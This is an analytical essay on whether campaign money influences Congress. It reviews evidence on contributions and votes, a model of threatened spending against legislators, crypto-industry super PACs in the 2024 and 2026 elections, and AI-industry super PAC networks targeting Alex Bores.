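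Ansolabehere and his colleagues had another reason to doubt that contributions change votes. One study they reviewed estimated that $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If contributions really brought such large returns, other industries should have rushed to give. Yet only 4 percent of PAC contributions were near the legal limit in 2000, and 40 percent of the 500 largest companies had no PAC. Bombardini and Trebbi reply that PAC money is only a small part of what companies spend on influence. When they added lobbying, politically useful charity, connections to officials and employees' votes, the average large company's total came to $7 million in 2015–16, or about 0.05 percent of revenue. That total shows that companies take politics seriously, but not that contributions change votes.

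### An experiment on access

Contributions may help donors get meetings with legislators even if they do not change votes. Kalla and Broockman tested this in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal group that supported a bill to ban a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 House members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill and asked each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. In 64 randomly chosen emails, CREDO described these people as "local campaign donors", and in the other 127 as "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same.

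Eight of the 64 offices that heard about the donations (12.5 percent) offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 percent). The shares offering a meeting with any senior official were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. The shares offering a meeting of any kind were closer, at 48.4 and 43.3 percent, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Hearing about the donations therefore seems to have affected who came to the meeting more than whether there was one.

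CREDO assigned the wording at random, so friendlier offices were no more likely to hear about the donations, and reverse causation cannot explain the result. The offices may still have read the word "donor" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. CREDO never said that its members had given to the legislator whose office it contacted, and Kalla and Broockman argue that donors who hand over large checks in person probably get at least as much attention as these strangers did. But a big tech company's lobbyists may already get meetings because the company employs people in the district or knows the subject, in which case a contribution would add less.

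The experiment provides little evidence about what happens after the meeting. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine of the members cosponsored it during the study, the same proportion in each group.

### The 2006 vote on net neutrality

In June 2006 the House voted 269 to 152 against an amendment by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to protect net neutrality. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers may not block, slow or favor particular websites and services. The telephone and cable companies that controlled the connections to people's homes opposed the amendment. Google, Amazon and other companies that depended on those connections supported it, so members had to vote against one part of the industry or the other.

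Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2017), in *Fifty Shades of Green*, added up what each side had given to every representative, including money from PACs, top executives and trade associations. They then estimated how the money related to the vote, controlling for party, ideology and the district's median income. Each $1,000 from the telephone and cable side was associated with 2.6 percent higher odds of voting against the amendment, and each $1,000 from Google and Amazon's side with 24 percent lower odds.

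Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a member equally likely to vote either way has odds of 1. If the estimates measured the effect of money, $10,000 from the telephone and cable side would raise that member's odds of voting no to 1.29, a 56 percent chance. The same amount from the side of Google and Amazon would cut the odds to 0.06, a 6 percent chance. It is hard to believe that a sum no larger than one PAC's legal maximum could have so large an effect. More likely, the companies that favored net neutrality gave mostly to members who already agreed with them, and the estimate reflects that choice.

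Controlling for party and ideology only partly solves this problem, because two Democrats with similar records may still have different views on internet policy. Ferguson and his colleagues call the design "second-best". They would have preferred to follow the same members from one vote to the next, but the House rarely votes on net neutrality.

*Party doesn't govern lawmakers' stance on net neutrality*, a 2014 Los Angeles Times column that used data from the research group MapLight, linked members' positions to cable industry contributions more than to party. In the 2006 vote, however, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to support the amendment. Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, built a machine-learning model that predicted roll-call votes with over 90 percent accuracy, and found that a member's financial backers helped predict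 votes in both chambers. This does not show that contributions change votes, because backers would be just as useful for prediction if donors gave only to members who already agreed with them.

### Following the same members over time

The stronger study by Ferguson and his colleagues is about banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and the House later voted on several bills to weaken it. Nearly the whole financial industry wanted those bills to pass, so there was little money on the other side, unlike in many tech disputes. The researchers followed House Democrats who had voted for Dodd-Frank through five of these votes between October 2013 and January 2015. Given their votes for the law, none of these members was a consistent ally of the banks.

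For every $100,000 a Democrat had received from the financial industry, the odds of voting to weaken the law were 13.9 percent higher. For a member who would otherwise have had a 25 percent chance of doing so, $100,000 would raise the chance to about 27.5 percent, and $300,000 to about 33 percent. Democrats who sided with the banks had often received $200,000 to $300,000. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) restate this result in *Move Fast and Break Everything* and report a similar link between money and House Democrats' votes on a crypto bill.

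Ferguson and his colleagues are too confident that their design rules out almost every alternative explanation. Their equation uses a random intercept, rather than the separate average for each member in the strictest test by Ansolabehere and colleagues. A random intercept allows members to differ but still relies partly on comparing Democrats who received a lot of bank money with those who received little. A moderate Democrat who had voted for Dodd-Frank with misgivings might attract more bank money and also be readier to weaken the law. The researchers do control for how conservative each member's record was, which should remove some of this difference.

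Another weakness is that the contributions counted for the June 2014 vote cover the whole 2013–14 election cycle, including money given after the vote, some of which may have been a reward.

In October 2013, 36 of 120 Democrats sided with the banks and voted to weaken the law, but in February 2014 only 3 of 121 did. The researchers used the same contribution totals for both votes, so those totals cannot explain the drop. The content of the bills and the pressure around them presumably mattered much more.

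Democrats who were leaving Congress were almost three times as likely as other Democrats to side with the banks. If members did so mainly to fund their next campaign, those who were leaving should have been less likely to. Ferguson and his colleagues suspect that some were hoping for jobs in the industry, and a few were running for the Senate. A company's donation may be a sign of a wider relationship with a member, so an estimate of the donation's effect on votes can also include the effects of that relationship.

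### What direct giving can plausibly buy

Of the benefits that firms may get from contributions, meetings with politicians have the best evidence. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has said that the company's PAC matters because its checks get his staff invited to politicians' dinners and weekend retreats. In remarks quoted by Public Citizen, he described calling members of Congress he did not know and hearing that "your folks have always shown up for me at my events". According to a press account that Public Citizen also quotes, Smith called two dozen lawmakers when Microsoft's attempt to buy TikTok's U.S. business ran into trouble in 2020, and he had the support he needed within 48 hours. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, still rejected Microsoft's offer.

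Changing a bill's text is also easier than changing a vote, since few voters follow the drafting. The 2008 housing rescue law included Hope for Homeowners, a program meant to help people behind on their mortgages. Ferguson and his colleagues describe how the lenders' lobbyists worked on it with congressional staff. In the final version, lenders could choose whether to take part, and borrowers faced high fees and had to share half of any future rise in their home's value with the government. The program had refinanced only 25 loans when BusinessWeek reported on it in 2009. Members who voted for the law could say they had helped homeowners. In 2014 bank lobbyists got a clause weakening Dodd-Frank into a bill that funded the federal government, so members could vote against the clause only by voting against the budget. Both cases involved contributions as well as lobbying, and nobody can say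 how much the contributions added.

Delaying a bill is even easier for a member, who can ask for another hearing or question a definition without ever voting no. Financial lobbyists told BusinessWeek that their strategy on mortgage relief had been to delay. Delay can also help tech firms that oppose a bill, because bills expire if they haven't passed by the end of a Congress.

Companies also give as if they valued legislators' committee work. Corporate PACs favor members of powerful committees, particularly those that oversee their business, and research that Kalla and Broockman cite found that companies tend to cut their contributions when a member leaves such a committee. Every representative has one vote on the floor, so a company that wanted only floor votes would have little reason to care who sits on which committee. But the pattern could also fit a theory, described by Ansolabehere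 and his colleagues, in which powerful legislators threaten companies with regulation or hostile hearings to make them contribute. In that case, a tech company might give to a committee chair for years to avoid trouble without changing the chair's mind.

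## The threat to spend against a legislator, and the crypto industry's use of it

Studies of contributions and votes cannot count money that a company only threatens to spend on a legislator's opponent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models these threats mathematically. Crypto companies have since tried the tactic with sums far larger than a PAC could give in the elections the paper studied.

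### How a threat can be worth more than a gift

The model covers a general election between two candidates, A and B, and a single interest group. The group wants one policy, such as a subsidy, and does not mind who wins as long as the winner supports it. Voters dislike the policy, so a candidate loses some votes by supporting it. The candidates care only about winning.

The group first tells the candidates what it will pay. Its offer to A can depend on what both candidates do. For example, it can offer A $2,000 for supporting the policy and threaten to give B $10,000 if A refuses. The candidates then decide how far to support the policy, the group pays, and the election takes place. In most earlier models, the group bargained with each candidate separately, so a candidate who refused lost only the contribution.

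The median voter, the one in the middle of the electorate, decides the election. The probability that this voter picks A is:

*P(A wins) = 1 − F[−b − (W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB)]*

Here b is how far the electorate leans toward A before the campaign starts. τA and τB are how much each candidate supports the group's policy. W is the effect of that support on voters, which is zero for no support and increasingly negative as support grows. mA and mB are the candidates' campaign money. A random shock, which may help either side, covers everything else that could happen before election day, and F gives the probability that the shock falls below a given value. A wins unless the shock is bad enough to cancel all of A's advantages.

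Chamon and Kaplan also use a simpler version, in which the shock is equally likely to take any value between −K and K and support for the policy costs votes at a constant rate:

*P(A wins) = 1/2 + (b − τA + τB + mA − mB) ÷ 2K*

The paper's example is an offer of $2,000 to A, with a threat to give B $10,000 if A refuses. To see how the two add up, suppose, with invented numbers in units of $1,000, that b is 10, K is 100 and B does not support the policy. Without the group, A has a 55 percent chance of winning. If A refuses the offer and B gets $10,000, A's chance falls to 50 percent. If A accepts the $2,000 but loses 12 units by supporting the policy, the sum is 10 − 12 + 2 = 0, and A's chance is again 50 percent. So A can give the group $12,000 worth of support and be no worse off than after refusing. A gift of $2,000 without the threat would have bought only $2,000 worth.

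B receives nothing, but if B refuses to help, the group will give A $10,000 instead of $2,000, so B will also provide up to $8,000 worth of support. The group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, and the filings show only the $2,000.

The group does best to threaten both candidates and pay neither in a close race, and to pay the likely winner in a lopsided one. Paying one candidate weakens the threat against the opponent, but that matters little if the opponent is going to lose anyway.

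Chamon and Kaplan checked these predictions against PAC contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that divided their money between the parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even where the winner got 51 percent of the vote or less, only 7.4 percent of their money was "redundant" in this way, whereas standard models predicted an even split. These PACs also gave more to candidates who won easily (about $182,000 on average, in 2010 dollars) than to candidates in close races (about $133,000).

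Both patterns fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that companies pay for meetings with people who will hold office. Such companies would avoid likely losers without threatening anyone. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example of retaliation is the tobacco industry, whose PACs cut the Democrats' share of their contributions from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, after Democrats had backed laws and lawsuits against the industry.

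### Why contribution limits weaken threats

A group cannot credibly threaten to give an opponent more than the law allows, so when the limit is $10,000, one PAC can threaten at most $10,000 in direct gifts. If Congress cut the limit to $5,000, A in the example above would give only $7,000 worth of support for the same $2,000 gift.

A stricter limit can also lead groups to give more. It weakens threats, which makes actual gifts more useful, so a group that relied on threats may start giving. Contributions then rise while the group's influence falls, which makes the total amount given a poor measure of influence.

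The sugar industry's contributions looked tiny compared with the value of its subsidies, which is one reason Ansolabehere and his colleagues doubted that contributions buy policy. In 1998, 11 sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House winner. Across 435 seats, that comes to $48 million in possible threats, about 40 times what the industry's PACs gave to House candidates. Chamon and Kaplan call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it shows only that threats could be large enough to matter, not that sugar producers made any.

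In 2010 two federal court decisions, including *Citizens United*, allowed unlimited independent spending by super PACs. In the model, this change always increases interest groups' influence but not necessarily their spending. A small group will probably spend more, but a large one may spend less, because a legislator who knows that it could spend $10 million may give in before it spends anything. However, every dollar in the model is equally persuasive, whereas the fortieth advertisement a voter sees surely does less than the first, so a threat of $10 million is worth much less than a thousand threats of $10,000.

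### From general elections to primaries

Chamon and Kaplan note that interest groups often punish incumbents in primaries, but their model does not cover them. Applying it to primaries is therefore an inference, and it requires replacing B with a challenger from A's own party and the general electorate with primary voters.

A threat probably works better in a primary. Fewer people vote and they cannot use party labels to choose between candidates, so the same advertising has more effect. Attacking a Democrat in a safely Democratic district also does not change which party controls the House, so a super PAC risks less anger from the party as a whole.

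But a primary may have no opponent for the group to fund, while a general election nearly always does. A super PAC's ads can't take the nomination from an incumbent who is unopposed. If several candidates are running, attacking one may help another whom the group likes even less. In the model, voters also dislike the group's policy and know where the candidates stand on it. If voters have never heard of the bill, A loses no votes by supporting it, and even a small threat is enough to win A's support.

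### What makes a threat believable

The model assumes the group will carry out its threat. But once a legislator has voted no, spending $10 million against them will not change that vote, and the group may prefer to keep the money. Its main reason to spend is to convince other legislators that its next threat is real. That reason is much stronger for an industry that expects to need votes in Congress for years than for a company that cares about a single bill.

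Legislators must also believe that the money exists. In September 2025 a new crypto group, the Fellowship PAC, said it had $100 million in commitments, but its January filing showed no receipts and no cash, according to *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (2026) by Molly White, a critic of the industry who tracks its political spending. The Fellowship PAC had spent $4.5 million by November 11, 2026, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026).

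A threat to spend against legislators works better if they know what the group will punish, and it works only if they believe that giving in will protect them. If they expect the group to attack them either way, they have no reason to change their votes.

A threat can fail for several reasons. Voters may learn who is paying for the advertisements and hold it against the candidate who benefits. The attack may also help its target raise money. The model has only one interest group, but when rich firms are on both sides of an issue, as with app stores, a legislator threatened by one may be protected by another's spending.

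A group may also have too many targets to carry out its threats. With $10 million, it can threaten every member of Congress as long as nearly all of them give in. If 20 members refuse at once, it has $500,000 to spend against each. Threats should therefore be least effective when legislators refuse together, for instance because their party has taken a position.

### Fairshake and its 2024 targets

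Fairshake is a super PAC that crypto companies finance to elect friendly members of Congress and defeat critics. Its two affiliates are Protect Progress, which supports Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans. According to White, by early 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase had given $56 million toward that year's elections, the payments company Ripple $48 million and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz $24 million. Axios' *GOP to crypto* reports that Fairshake has used letter grades from Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase backs, to choose whom to support or oppose. Legislators can therefore look up how the industry rates them.

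Fairshake's first well-known target was Katie Porter, a California Democrat who ran for the Senate in 2024. Porter had said little about crypto but was close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic. Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements that accused Porter of taking money from drug, oil and bank interests and did not mention crypto. She finished third in the March top-two primary, about 16 points behind the Republican Steve Garvey, who came second. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who came first, had far more money than Porter and ran advertisements that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans. Given the gap, Porter would probably have lost anyway. But such an attack can still frighten others, because they cannot tell how much the spending contributed to the defeat.

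Fairshake also spent about $2 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York and more than $1 million against Cori Bush of Missouri, two House Democrats who lost their primaries that summer. In both races a super PAC tied to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent several times as much, so Fairshake probably contributed little to the defeats.

The largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was an outspoken critic of crypto. Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat him, Axios reported, and took credit when he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump carried by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential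 candidate. The crypto money may have mattered in a race that close, but Trump's margin is enough to explain the loss without it.

The candidates that crypto super PACs backed in 2024 won 53 of 58 races, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That record reflects the groups' choice of races more than their effect on the results. White found that 32 of the 39 candidates Stand With Crypto endorsed that year were incumbents, and forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

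Some politicians did change their positions. Chris Pappas, a New Hampshire Democrat who voted against two pro-crypto bills in 2024, went from an F to an A in Stand With Crypto's ratings within eight months of 2025, while he was preparing a Senate campaign. Brown also softened his position. When he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, his campaign said he recognized crypto as part of the economy and would "keep an open mind". Neither man has said that he acted out of fear, and Pappas may have moved because a Senate candidate has to appeal to more kinds of voters than a House member does. But both changes came after the industry had shown that it would spend against its critics, as the model predicts.

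Politicians who become friendlier to crypto are not always rewarded for it. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, had associated bitcoin with crime in 2017 but was friendlier to crypto by 2024. Fairshake still spent more than $10 million on his Democratic opponent, Elissa Slotkin. According to White, Rogers remarked that a better grade apparently cost $3 million.

### The 2026 primaries

Fairshake started 2026 with $193 million, enough to run a $1.4 million campaign against each of the 134 House Democrats who voted against the CLARITY Act, the industry's main bill, in 2025. The threat to any single House Democrat was therefore large. In the Senate, where a serious campaign costs tens of millions, the same money would cover three or four races.

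Al Green, a Houston Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, had voted against both of the industry's priority bills and had an F from Stand With Crypto. After Texas redrew its districts, he faced Christian Menefee, a fellow Democrat with an A, in a primary runoff. Protect Progress had spent more than $1.5 million supporting Menefee before the runoff, nearly two-thirds of all crypto super PAC spending in Texas at that point. Green complained on the House floor that the people who give such grades will do "whatever they can" to unseat a member. Crypto was openly debated in this race, as it had not been in Porter's. Menefee defended his position, saying that many young, Black and brown residents of the district owned crypto and that he could not protect them by refusing to engage.

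Menefee won, but he had other advantages. He was 37 and Green was 78, in a year when Democratic primary voters rejected several older incumbents. The Texas Tribune reported that Menefee had far more campaign money. He was also an incumbent, having won a special election to the House in January. The new map had already set the two against each other, so Fairshake did not have to find a challenger. The result is therefore a poor guide to how $1.5 million would affect an incumbent whose district had not been redrawn. Still, it gives other members of the committee a second example of a critic who lost after the industry had spent money.

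The crypto industry's spending for Barry Moore, who won Alabama's Republican Senate primary, rewarded an ally. Moore, a House member, was running for an open seat, so the spending didn't punish a sitting legislator. He also had Trump's endorsement, which matters more in an Alabama Republican primary than any position on crypto and was a stronger argument to use in ads. In Kentucky the industry spent nearly $8 million on another House member, Andy Barr, who won the primary for Mitch McConnell's seat.

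The industry also lost expensive primaries. It spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate race, $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House race and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in a Florida House race, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026). All three won their primaries and then their seats in November. Stratton faced about as much hostile spending as Porter had, which makes it harder to attribute Porter's defeat to the money. In competitive primaries and runoffs, crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million, $30.8 million of it on the winning side.

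### November 2026

In the general election, crypto super PACs again tried to defeat Brown, spending more than $40 million to support the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million against Brown (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Brown won. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite nearly $2 million in crypto spending. In Nebraska, the industry spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent, who lost to the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts.

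A Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Supporting 74 favorites makes sense in Chamon and Kaplan's model, in which a group pays likely winners for their support, though it looks wasteful as a way to change who wins. White's explanation, that Fairshake is rewarding loyalty and improving its win rate, is compatible with this. Fairshake's caution earlier in the year also fits the model, because money that a group has not committed can still threaten both parties. Republicans had advanced the industry's bills and were angry that Fairshake, then holding $165 million, would not say whether it would oppose Brown.

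The Ohio spending does not fit the model, which predicts threats but no payments in a close race. The industry spent $64 million there, behaving like a group that cares who wins, perhaps because it wanted Republicans to keep control of the Senate. The candidate it attacked had softened on crypto, and Osborn had also spoken well of it. Democrats deciding whether a friendlier position would protect them now have two examples in which it did not.

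White argues that Fairshake's influence depends on legislators being afraid and that they now have much less reason to be. This is probably right about general elections, although Democrats gained seats across the country in 2026 and might have beaten Husted and Steil whatever the industry did. If Ohio's Republican lean explains much of Brown's defeat in 2024, the national swing also explains much of his victory in 2026, so neither result clearly shows what crypto money can do. The primaries are a better guide to the threat against House Democrats in safe seats, and the industry's record in them is mixed.

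### Votes on crypto bills in the House

In May 2024, two months after Porter lost her primary, the House passed the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21), which would have set rules for trading crypto assets and for deciding which agency supervises them. The vote was 279 to 136, and 71 Democrats voted yes although the Biden administration opposed the bill.

In July 2025 the House passed two more bills that the industry wanted. The GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), received 102 Democratic votes, and Trump signed it into law. The CLARITY Act, which is similar in scope to FIT21, received 78, which Ferguson and colleagues describe as more than double the number expected. They take the two votes as a sign that crypto was gaining support among Democrats.

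The change looks smaller when compared with FIT21. About 35 percent of the Democrats who voted supported FIT21, and 37 percent supported CLARITY. Between the two votes the industry had spent more than $40 million to defeat Brown, and a larger rise in support would be expected if that had frightened many House Democrats. But Democrats also no longer had a president of their own party who opposed the bill, and the new president was an opponent whose family was making money from crypto, which gave them a new reason to vote no. These changes could have hidden an increase in fear.

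GENIUS drew 24 more Democrats than CLARITY. The two votes took place in the same week, with practically identical contributions and threats behind them, so the contents of the bills must explain most of the difference. GENIUS was narrower, and it appeared to ban interest on stablecoins. According to Ferguson and colleagues, that provision was a major reason traditional banks, which compete with stablecoin issuers for deposits, did not fight the bill hard. Members could therefore support the crypto companies without offending the banks.

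Some of the industry's gains come from helping to elect new members, a selection effect. In 2025, crypto super PACs spent $1 million in a Virginia special election to support James Walkinshaw, who succeeded a Democratic critic of Trump's crypto dealings. White describes two new Florida Republicans' votes for GENIUS and CLARITY as an immediate return on the industry's money. But nearly all House Republicans voted for both bills, so the money probably did not change those votes.

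### The regression on House Democrats

Ferguson and colleagues tested whether crypto money helped to predict how 212 House Democrats voted on GENIUS and CLARITY. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes vote. The equation, where p is the probability of a yes vote, is:

*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β0 + β1 × Hispanic share + β2 × high-income share + β3 × ideology (first scale) + β4 × ideology (second scale) + β5 × crypto money*

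The Hispanic share is the percentage of a district's residents who are Hispanic, and the high-income share is the percentage of households earning more than $200,000 a year. The two ideology scales are based on members' other votes. The first runs from left to right, and scholars disagree about what the second measures. Crypto money is the total, in thousands of dollars, that the researchers could trace from the industry to each member over the 2022 and 2024 election cycles and the first part of the 2026 cycle.

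The table shows by what factor one more unit of each multiplies the odds of a yes vote:

| One more unit of | GENIUS | CLARITY |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share (1 percentage point) | 1.028 | 1.030 |
| High-income share (1 percentage point) | 1.066 | 1.074 |
| First ideology scale (1 point to the right, from −100 to 100) | 1.105 | 1.103 |
| Second ideology scale (1 point) | 1.047 | 1.055 |
| Crypto money ($1,000) | 1.002 | 1.001 |

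Each extra $1,000 was associated with 0.2 percent higher odds of voting for GENIUS, a statistically significant result. The estimate for CLARITY, 0.1 percent, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

For $100,000, the factor applies 100 times, and 1.002 to the power of 100 is about 1.22, so the odds of a yes vote on GENIUS are about 22 percent higher. A member with an even chance of voting yes would go to 55 percent, and one with a 25 percent chance to about 29 percent. On CLARITY, the same $100,000 would move the even-chance member to only 52.5 percent. Because the published coefficient is rounded, the true increase in the odds for GENIUS could be anywhere from about 16 to 28 percent, even before allowing for statistical error.

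Most House Democrats received much less. About 22 percent got nothing, 55 percent got less than $10,000 and 80 percent got less than $100,000. For a member with an even chance, $10,000 adds half a percentage point. The estimate implies a noticeable change only for the roughly one-fifth who received more than $100,000, and a very large one for the few who received a million dollars or more. Receiving $100,000 was associated with about the same difference in odds as a shift of two points to the right on the first ideology scale.

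The regression cannot show that the money caused the votes. Fairshake chooses its beneficiaries partly by their crypto ratings, so money goes to members who already agree with the industry. Ferguson and his colleagues followed the same members through several votes in their Dodd-Frank study, but here they compare different members once, and they acknowledge that factors they did not examine may be at work. Including FIT21 votes in the regression would help, because it could show whether money was associated with a change of position among members who had opposed the industry in 2024.

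They found that neither a member's margin of victory nor the gap between Trump's and Kamala Harris's vote in the district helped to predict the member's vote. If Democrats had voted yes because they feared losing a close general election to a candidate with crypto money, those in marginal seats should have been more likely to vote yes. The finding does not rule out fear of a primary, which would weigh most on members in safe seats.

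### Reward and fear in the same number

About 66 percent of the money measure is advertising by crypto super PACs, and the rest is contributions to committees linked to the member, most of them subject to legal limits. The measure puts a member who received a $5,000 check on the same scale as one who benefited from $500,000 in advertisements, though only the second has seen firsthand what a super PAC can do.

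Ferguson and colleagues subtract money that super PACs spent against a member, but their number captures little of this punishment because Andrea Salinas of Oregon was the only Democrat in the study who had faced such an attack. In her 2022 primary, a super PAC linked to FTX, a crypto exchange that later collapsed, spent against her while supporting one of her rivals. The other House candidates whom crypto super PACs attacked were not in this Congress, so a study of sitting members leaves them out.

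Suppose two Democrats vote for GENIUS, one because Protect Progress spent $500,000 to elect her and the other because he fears the industry will spend against him as it did against Porter. In the data, she has $500,000 in support and he has none, just like a member who ignored the industry and voted no. Votes cast out of fear would therefore tend to weaken the link between money and yes votes, and the regression could underestimate the industry's influence while overestimating the effect of the money it spent.

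Even the first member's motive is unclear. She may be grateful, or she may hope for another $500,000. She may also worry that the group will spend the money on a rival next time, as happened to Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat. Crypto groups helped elect him in 2024, then spent more than $200,000 against him in 2026, though he won. In Chamon and Kaplan's terms, the gift and the threat are parts of one offer, and the total she received is not enough to separate them.

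A better test would compare how members who had received no crypto money voted before and after an attack on a similar member. Green's defeat and Brown's victory both allow this comparison. If fear of such attacks affects votes, Democrats in safe House seats should have become friendlier to the industry after Green's defeat, and senators less friendly after Brown's victory.

The measure also leaves out crypto money that went to party committees. Ferguson and colleagues found that large sums went to the Democratic National Committee and to party leaders. A member could feel pressure through the leadership without receiving any of this money directly.

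### CLARITY in the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee approved the CLARITY Act earlier in 2026 with the votes of all 13 Republicans and two of the 11 Democrats. On September 15 the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill, well short of the 60 votes needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Four Republicans voted against it, and no Democrat voted for it.

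The vote was a strong test of the threat. The election was seven weeks away, and the industry had shown in Ohio that it would spend tens of millions against a senator. Fairshake had also backed winning Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan and Arizona in 2024, so some Democrats had reason for gratitude as well as fear. Yet no Democrat voted for the bill. A senator who votes no with the whole party runs less risk than one who does so alone, since no super PAC can attack every opponent and only a third of the Senate faces election at a time. The vote is weaker evidence of what Democrats thought of the bill's substance, because they objected to particular provisions and some may have wanted a different version to pass.

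The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless Congress passes it first (Daodu 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). In mid-November, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a retiring Wyoming Republican, was still arguing that it closes a loophole Democrats had raised (Daodu 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). In a study, the crypto exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research judged passage before the deadline possible but unlikely (reported in Bulusu 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*). If the bill expires, its supporters will have to start again in a Democratic-controlled Senate that includes Brown.

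## AI industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors copied the crypto industry's model for the 2026 elections, but they built two networks of super PACs that made opposing demands of Congress. A legislator weighing a vote on AI therefore had to consider two sets of donors. The two networks spent against each other in the race that drew the most money.

### The two networks

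The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake, and that the other, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican consulting firm. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites federal filings showing $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. This money came from the Brockmans personally and from investors, not from OpenAI, though journalists often call the network OpenAI-linked.

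The network wants light federal rules that would override state AI laws. Its leaders describe this as support for regulation. Vlasto said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the candidates the network backs will pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework".

Public First formed a few months later to counter it, under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. It wants AI companies to tell the public more about their systems, and it favors export controls on AI chips and rules to address high risks. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress sets a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

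Anthropic, the network's best-known donor, gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network. Anthropic (2026) stated that the nonprofit cannot use the gifts to influence any candidate's election. But with $40 million for its policy work, the nonprofit can put more of its other donations into campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of federal records for the Intercept (Sledge, 2026).

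Anthropic is not the only source of the money. Carson told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2026) that $30 million had come from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic's share at that point was $20 million. Outsiders cannot check these figures because this type of nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

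Leading the Future's main super PAC names its donors, but its spending is harder to follow. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the Intercept's findings.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, its Democratic arm, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, its Republican arm.

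Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that ads on both sides often did not mention AI. Voters could not learn from those ads what either network wanted from Congress. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms also changed their tone toward Trump to suit the audience. Crypto groups had likewise avoided mentioning crypto in their ads.

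### Why Alex Bores became a target

Jerry Nadler's retirement opened the seat in New York's 12th district, which covers the middle and upper parts of Manhattan. The district is among the most Democratic in the country, so the June primary would in effect choose the new member. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former engineer at the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents.

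Leading the Future made Bores its first target within weeks. In a statement carried by Newsio (2025), its leaders said the bill was typical of ill-informed and inconsistent state rules, which they expected to hold the United States back and help China take the lead in AI. The network opposed a sitting legislator because of a bill, although this was not a primary challenge in the usual sense, since Bores was not defending a seat in Congress.

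Compromise did not protect the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future accepted the amended version that became law in December 2025, Newsday reported, but kept spending against him. Sherrod Brown's softer line on crypto did not protect him either.

The network's first advertisement attacked Bores over AI regulation, according to the news site NOTUS. Later ones moved to a subject more likely to anger Manhattan Democrats, saying he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir building technology that immigration officers used for deportations. Bores says he quit the company in 2019 because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

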